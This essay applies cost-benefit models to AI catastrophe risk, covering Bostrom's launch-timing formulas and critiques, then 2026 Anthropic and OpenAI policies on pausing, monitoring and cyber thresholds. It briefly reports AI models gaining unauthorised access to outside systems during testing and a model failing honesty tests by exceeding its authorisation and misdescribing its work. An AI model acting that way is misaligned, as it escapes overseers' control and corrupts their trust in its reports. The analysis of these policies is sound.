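Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion programme can be seen as a choice between a modest gain and a lower risk. It would cost each American about $120 a year for ten years, which they could otherwise spend on themselves. Even with cautious assumptions, the reduction in risk would be worth nearly $2,000 per person. About 80% of the American life-years saved would go to people already alive, and those life-years alone are worth about $517 billion. The benefits are more than 20 times the costs when calculated with Shulman and Thornley's preferred estimate of the risk reduction, the Department of Transportation's main figure of $11.8 million per life, and a lower discount rate.

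This strongly supports the programme as a whole but is less informative about AI. Shulman and Thornley itemise costs of about $320 billion, nearly all for defences against pandemics, including a system to monitor waterways and wastewater for unfamiliar pathogens. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion. They argue that the pandemic measures would pay for themselves just by making another disaster like Covid-19 less likely.

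On their cautious assumptions, that $10 billion would be worth spending if it lowered the probability of a global catastrophe by about 1.5 in 100,000. This reduction is 15 times the small cut in the worked example, but less than a sixth of the large one. The favourable result for pandemic defences doesn't show whether safety research can achieve it, which has to be judged from the research itself.

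Shulman and Thornley leave the value of future generations' existence out of their cost-benefit analysis. They think that treating the absence of those generations as an overwhelming loss would justify excessive sacrifices, such as cutting pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies that could rebuild civilisation. Voters would not keep a government that did this. Giving lexical priority to preventing extinction has the same problem. Cost-benefit analysis avoids the problem because it recommends spending only until people would rather keep their money than pay for a further reduction in risk. Anyone who wants governments to do more, for example by building refuges that mainly benefit later generations, can try to persuade people to pay for it.

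### When to launch superintelligence

In Jones's second model, large risks are acceptable because people live longer, and Bostrom builds his whole analysis around longer lives. For a choice between launching superintelligence now and never, he gets a 97% limit on acceptable risk by valuing a year of life centuries from now as much as next year. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the 1,400 years of life that a successful launch offers are worth about 33 years and the 40 years that people have now are worth about 18, so Bostrom's general formula gives a limit of 44%. Jones's model gives a limit of about 50% with Bostrom's death rate for a world with superintelligence and a risk aversion of 2.

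These are still very high limits, but launching now or never is rarely the real choice. Bostrom's next model allows for waiting while safety research continues. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1 in 40) and m₁ the rate after a successful one (1 in 1,400). Let r be the rate at which research reduces the risk of extinction. People alive today then have the longest life expectancy if the launch comes as soon as the risk is no higher than

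(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r).

Waiting another year costs each person a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch, and in return the launch becomes a little safer. Once the risk is low enough, the improvement is no longer worth the deaths. The formula gives these results:

| Yearly reduction in risk | Launch when the risk is | Wait, if it starts at 20% | Wait, if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
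| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Long delays make sense only when the starting risk is high and research reduces it steadily but not quickly. If progress is very slow, waiting achieves too little to be worthwhile, and if it is very fast, the work is soon done.

Discounting the future at 3% extends the 9.4-year wait to 11.3 years, because it reduces the value of the long lives that a launch offers. If life after the launch would also be twice as good as life now, the wait falls to 6.7 years. Bostrom allows for extra years losing value as a life gets longer, but his main version uses a risk aversion of only 0.26, taken from health studies. With a risk aversion of 1 or more, his formula would make dying immediately infinitely bad, so any risk of it would rule out an immediate launch.

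He then distinguishes the years before anyone can build such a system from a pause between building and releasing it. He expects safety to improve fastest just after the system is built, because researchers can learn more from the actual system than from theories about it. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts months or a few years, and it is sometimes worth building the system sooner to start the most productive safety work. He advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build the system quickly and then take time before releasing it.

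A further model includes safety tests. A system's true risk could be any of seven levels from 1% to 99%, and it fails each test with probability equal to its current risk. The tests reveal a very risky system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. Under the best policy, developers keep working on a system that fails repeatedly and usually release a promising one within a year or two. Testing helps only if the people in charge will let a failed test delay the release.

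Medical progress without superintelligence would strengthen the case for delaying its launch. If people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for a safer launch would carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years does now.

None of these models makes a modest gain worth a large risk. If AI gave everyone one extra month of life, on top of the 40 years they expect, that would justify a risk of only about 0.2%. An extra hour would justify a risk of about 3 in a million. The high limits on acceptable risk come from cases where AI multiplies people's remaining lifespans by 35, so a company can't use them to defend a product that saves time.

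### Extra weight for the sick and the old

Giving more weight to people who are worse off brings Bostrom's best launch date forward. Someone who is old, seriously ill or very poor has less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds. Many of these people would also die during a long delay. Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though poor countries have younger populations.

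The result depends on who counts as worse off. If people with few years left are worse off, the old get more weight and the launch should come sooner. If people who have lived fewer years so far are worse off, the young get more weight, which favours a later launch. Bostrom rejects the second view. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to it.

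The view most favourable to delay is that a life is complete at about 70, and years after that add little. The old would then have hardly anything to gain from a launch, while the young could lose decades. Bostrom thinks people who hold this view confuse age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

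### Objections to Bostrom's models

Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Nobody controls the launch date, and trying to delay it could move the work to less careful countries, push it into secret military programmes or lead to a permanent ban. He considers it less risky for a leading company to use up its lead taking extra precautions, because that kind of pause ends when a competitor catches up. He leaves the interests of future generations for later work.

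In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström, who has long written about AI risk and counts Bostrom among his main influences, finds these disclaimers inadequate. He objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Häggström thinks requiring everyone on Earth to agree may be too much, since it would amount to a ban, but he wants the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population before anyone takes such a risk. He also doubts that ordinary people want what the models assume. He thinks that if people were asked what chance of dying in an AI disaster they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, most would probably find the question absurd and not accept even 1%.

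Häggström calls the restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom present a case for launching early, then answer any criticism by saying that he was only working out what one perspective implies. Häggström thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for publishing this analysis first and postponing the one that includes future generations.

Other critics made similar points in online discussion of the paper, and Bostrom replied to some of them. He said he wouldn't endorse the perspective as the whole truth, but it could be one part of a more plausible view, and it helps to study the parts separately. His earlier papers had separately studied the perspective that includes all future people. He added that governments usually care about an even narrower group than he does, mainly their own living citizens. This is a fair defence of the paper as philosophy,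 but it doesn't help anyone who wants to use the results to guide policy, since they would first have to add back the considerations Bostrom left out.

Bostrom's model omits, among other things, the wish living people may have for humanity to continue after them. Bostrom considers people's concern for their children and grandchildren, but he thinks it roughly cancels out, because children also care about parents who can't wait long. Nothing similar offsets a wish for later generations to exist. One critic added this wish to the model by supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of the future. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's original formula recommends waiting eight months. The critic's change extends the wait to nearly 11 years and lowers the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%. Even a limited concern for the future therefore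 greatly weakens the case for launching early.

Critics also asked why the models assume that everyone would share in the longer lives. In a footnote, Bostrom suggests that the risk could stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies, not just the probability that everyone does. Under the simplest model, a launch would then be worthwhile even if it were certain to kill 97% of people, as long as the rest got 1,400 years, because 3% of 1,400 is 42, slightly more than the 40 years people have now. If nobody could tell who would survive, each person's life expectancy would rise by two years, though more than seven billion people would die. If the survivors were sure to be the people who owned the technology, almost everyone else would lose all their remaining years, but the average would still rise by the same amount.

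## How AI developers have made the trade-off in 2026

A few companies decide how much effort to spend on safety and when to release a dangerous system, whereas economic models leave the choice to a planner who counts everyone's gains and losses. Anthropic and OpenAI publicly explained several such decisions in 2026. Their explanations include rules for when to hold back, but the companies don't say how much benefit would justify a given risk of catastrophe. Several of the decisions followed incidents in which AI models gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during testing.

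### Moving engineers from products to security

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the clearest case of a developer reassigning scarce staff. The company temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Some researchers also left model training to work on safeguards and security. Anthropic disclosed this on 31 August, but the push began in early April, well before the incidents it reported in July. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

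Anthropic had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its newest model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and its staff were using AI agents on a scale that older monitoring couldn't handle. A stolen model could contribute to a catastrophe, whereas better reliability and privacy mostly protect customers from ordinary harms. The number of engineers transferred measures the company's effort, but Anthropic gives no estimate of how much the transfer lowered any risk. It also admits that the work did not cover tests that outside organisations run on its models, where the July incidents happened.

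During the push, security took precedence over other work, including research, where necessary. But a team could return to products once it met its exit criteria, whereas under lexical priority the engineers might never have returned.

A temporary transfer also gives up less than the choice in the worked example, since it postpones features instead of cancelling them. Suppose the postponed features would have saved 100 million users an hour each per year. Users would then lose 25 million hours, or about 2,850 person-years, from a three-month delay. The transfer would have a higher expected value if it lowered the probability of a catastrophe that kills a billion people by more than about 7 in 100 million. This break-even reduction is a quarter of the one in the worked example and is still far too small to measure.

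According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reported in November that dozens of engineers had moved from making models more capable to compliance, safety and monitoring, and that more than 100 other employees were in the process of moving.

### A pause that depends on competitors

For a package deal, rules about pausing matter more than transfers of staff, and Anthropic weakened its own rules in February.

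Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), the company described it as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep risks below acceptable levels. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy set out the safeguards required at each level of capability.

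In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, Anthropic promises a delay in only two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined at the time as those that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
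- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause dangerous AI development, citing a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

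The argument is reasonable up to a point, since a pause matters only if it changes the total risk. But every developer can make the same argument, and the two promises will seldom apply. Amodei himself says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the clear lead that one promise requires is unusual. The other promise no longer applies if even one competitor is careless.

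Outside those two situations, Anthropic weighs risks against benefits, and it must explain in regular Risk Reports whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. If its case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' systems already pose, its board and an oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

Anthropic has since softened the change. In April it added that it might also pause in other situations, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from July, says the company "would strongly consider" doing so. This leaves the decision to the company.

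The critic Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at the company, replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. The writer concedes that people could easily think the policy was a binding promise, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. One commenter on the post recalls employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. If they did, Anthropic may have wronged the people who relied on those assurances, even if the new policy leads to better results.

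### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, has a capability threshold called "Critical". A model reaches it in cybersecurity if, without a person guiding each step, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model, and it began to apply stricter controls before it was sure. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes some of the resulting delays and extra computing. The company paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models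 intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Monitoring used extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models used.

By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold (*Path to Astra*, 2026). It still planned to release the model soon because it believed its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". At first, only a small group of testers would have access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI warned other users that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security.

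When a model crosses the threshold, OpenAI therefore requires stronger safeguards, and it may release the model once it judges them good enough. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for an earlier model. The company relies on monitoring and other filters to stop the rest. It does not state how much remaining risk it would accept.

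The restrictions also delay some protection, because defenders of computer systems could use the same abilities to find and repair flaws. OpenAI planned to give more defenders access later. Restricting access lowers the risk of attacks by Astra's users, but it may also reduce safety by leaving other flaws open for longer.

In late September, OpenAI called off the October release of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, reports that the model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty. OpenAI said the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at staying within what it was authorised to do and at telling users what kind of work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

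OpenAI briefly went without a product update to lower the risk of unauthorised actions, then released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that this model is also at the Critical level for cybersecurity. It is OpenAI's first public model rated "High" for its ability to speed up AI development, and the company widened its monitoring and tightened its filters in response.

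OpenAI cited the model's behaviour, not a new level of capability, as its reason for cancelling GPT-6.1. A model that exceeds its instructions and misdescribes its work is also a bad product, so the decision shows little about what OpenAI would do if a safer choice were clearly bad for business.

### Can any benefit override these rules?

A capability threshold resembles a lexical rule only if no benefit can override it, and neither company claims that none can. A philosopher could still easily read lexical priority into a rule to stop until a system is safe.

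| Rule | What allows the developer to go ahead | Do benefits count in the stated test? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pause commitment before 2026 | Safeguards that keep risk at an acceptable level | No |
| Anthropic's 2026 policy, with a clear lead | A strong argument that risk is contained, or loss of the lead | No, but competition does |
| Anthropic's 2026 policy, in general | A judgement that benefits justify the risks | Yes |
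| OpenAI's Critical threshold | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm | No |

Anthropic's old commitment came closest to an absolute rule, but it allowed an "acceptable" level of risk. That made it more like a limit on probability, which causes its own problems when a company makes many separate decisions. OpenAI's test doesn't mention benefits either, but the word "sufficiently" allows them to influence the decision. A company that expected enormous gains from a model might accept weaker safeguards as sufficient without admitting it.

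Making the pause depend on competitors can be consistent with giving absolute priority to preventing catastrophe, though it looks like a retreat from that priority. Someone who holds it should choose whichever option makes catastrophe least likely, and if pausing alone would make the world less safe, as Anthropic fears, that option is to carry on. We therefore can't tell from the policy's wording whether Anthropic is weighing benefits against catastrophe or just trying to minimise the risk. The answer depends partly on whether a pause by one company would make catastrophe more likely. Anthropic argues that it would but gives no estimate.

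In 2023, Dan Hendrycks and co-authors proposed a stricter standard, under which the risk of catastrophe must be negligible. If "negligible" means below a fixed probability, no benefit can justify exceeding that limit. If the acceptable probability rises with the size of the benefit, the standard is still a way of weighing benefit against risk.

The difference is small for the saved hours, which justify almost no added risk anyway. It is larger for a permanent 1% rise in everyone's consumption, because that gain justifies a 1-in-600 risk under Jones's formulas, and few people would call that risk negligible. A fixed standard would also rule out Bostrom's case for an early launch.

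### The argument about slowing down

In September, Amodei argued in "We Must Pace the Frontier" that AI progress should slow down enough for safety to keep up. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do, and rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. If he is right, the benefits and risks of AI are less tightly linked than they seem, and a society can keep much of the benefit while lowering the risk.

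He wants Congress to require risk assessments, independent testing and outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. He also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help to build its successor. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, with an exemption for safety work. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company has also delayed pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model until at least January. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, according to UA.News.

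Critics object to the plan for several reasons. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, says that Amodei discusses controlling AI at length but never addresses how to control the officials who could shut it down. He also thinks the rules would let companies with large legal teams keep out newcomers. Freedom Bunker notes that Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, so a delay by Anthropic alone may do little to slow the field.

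Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. This gap is serious because, if careful work lowers the risk only slightly, a delay of a few months will not make the package deal acceptable.

Other critics doubt that superintelligence is coming at all. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Newport still calls the conduct behind one of the summer's incidents negligent. People who dismiss estimates of extinction risk can therefore support precautions against the smaller harms AI systems already cause, even if they see no need for a general slowdown.

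Hendrycks worries about how people at AI companies reason. In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), he claims that a large fraction of AI developers, unlike the wider population, are utilitarians or lean that way, and that they might risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful AIs. Someone who values AI happiness as much as human happiness could accept human extinction if it led to enough AI happiness.

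The companies' explanations for their 2026 decisions don't use this argument, so they are not evidence that it influenced those decisions. Defenders of utilitarianism can reply that an unwelcome conclusion doesn't refute a moral theory. Adding up well-being across the far future can equally support extreme caution if the well-being at stake is that of future humans. Hendrycks's criticism is strongest as an argument that a small group with unusual values shouldn't risk everyone else's lives without their consent.

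### Other reasons for the same decisions

Moral priorities are only one possible explanation for what the companies did. Stronger security protects the public from stolen models, but it also protects Anthropic's most valuable property. Competition affects the timing of releases, and OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra two days before Anthropic's shares began trading. Law also matters, and Anthropic acknowledges that its scaling policy may help it meet some regulatory requirements. The company addresses others, such as those in California's SB 53, in separate documents.

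Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check when the company originally planned to start pre-training, or when the work will count as safe enough to begin. Anthropic also kept releasing products during the autumn. But in its October stock-market filing, it had already told investors about a delay of more than a month and warned that safety measures could slow its progress and reduce its revenue. A false statement in the filing would carry legal risk, so even this sceptical writer believes the company postponed something.
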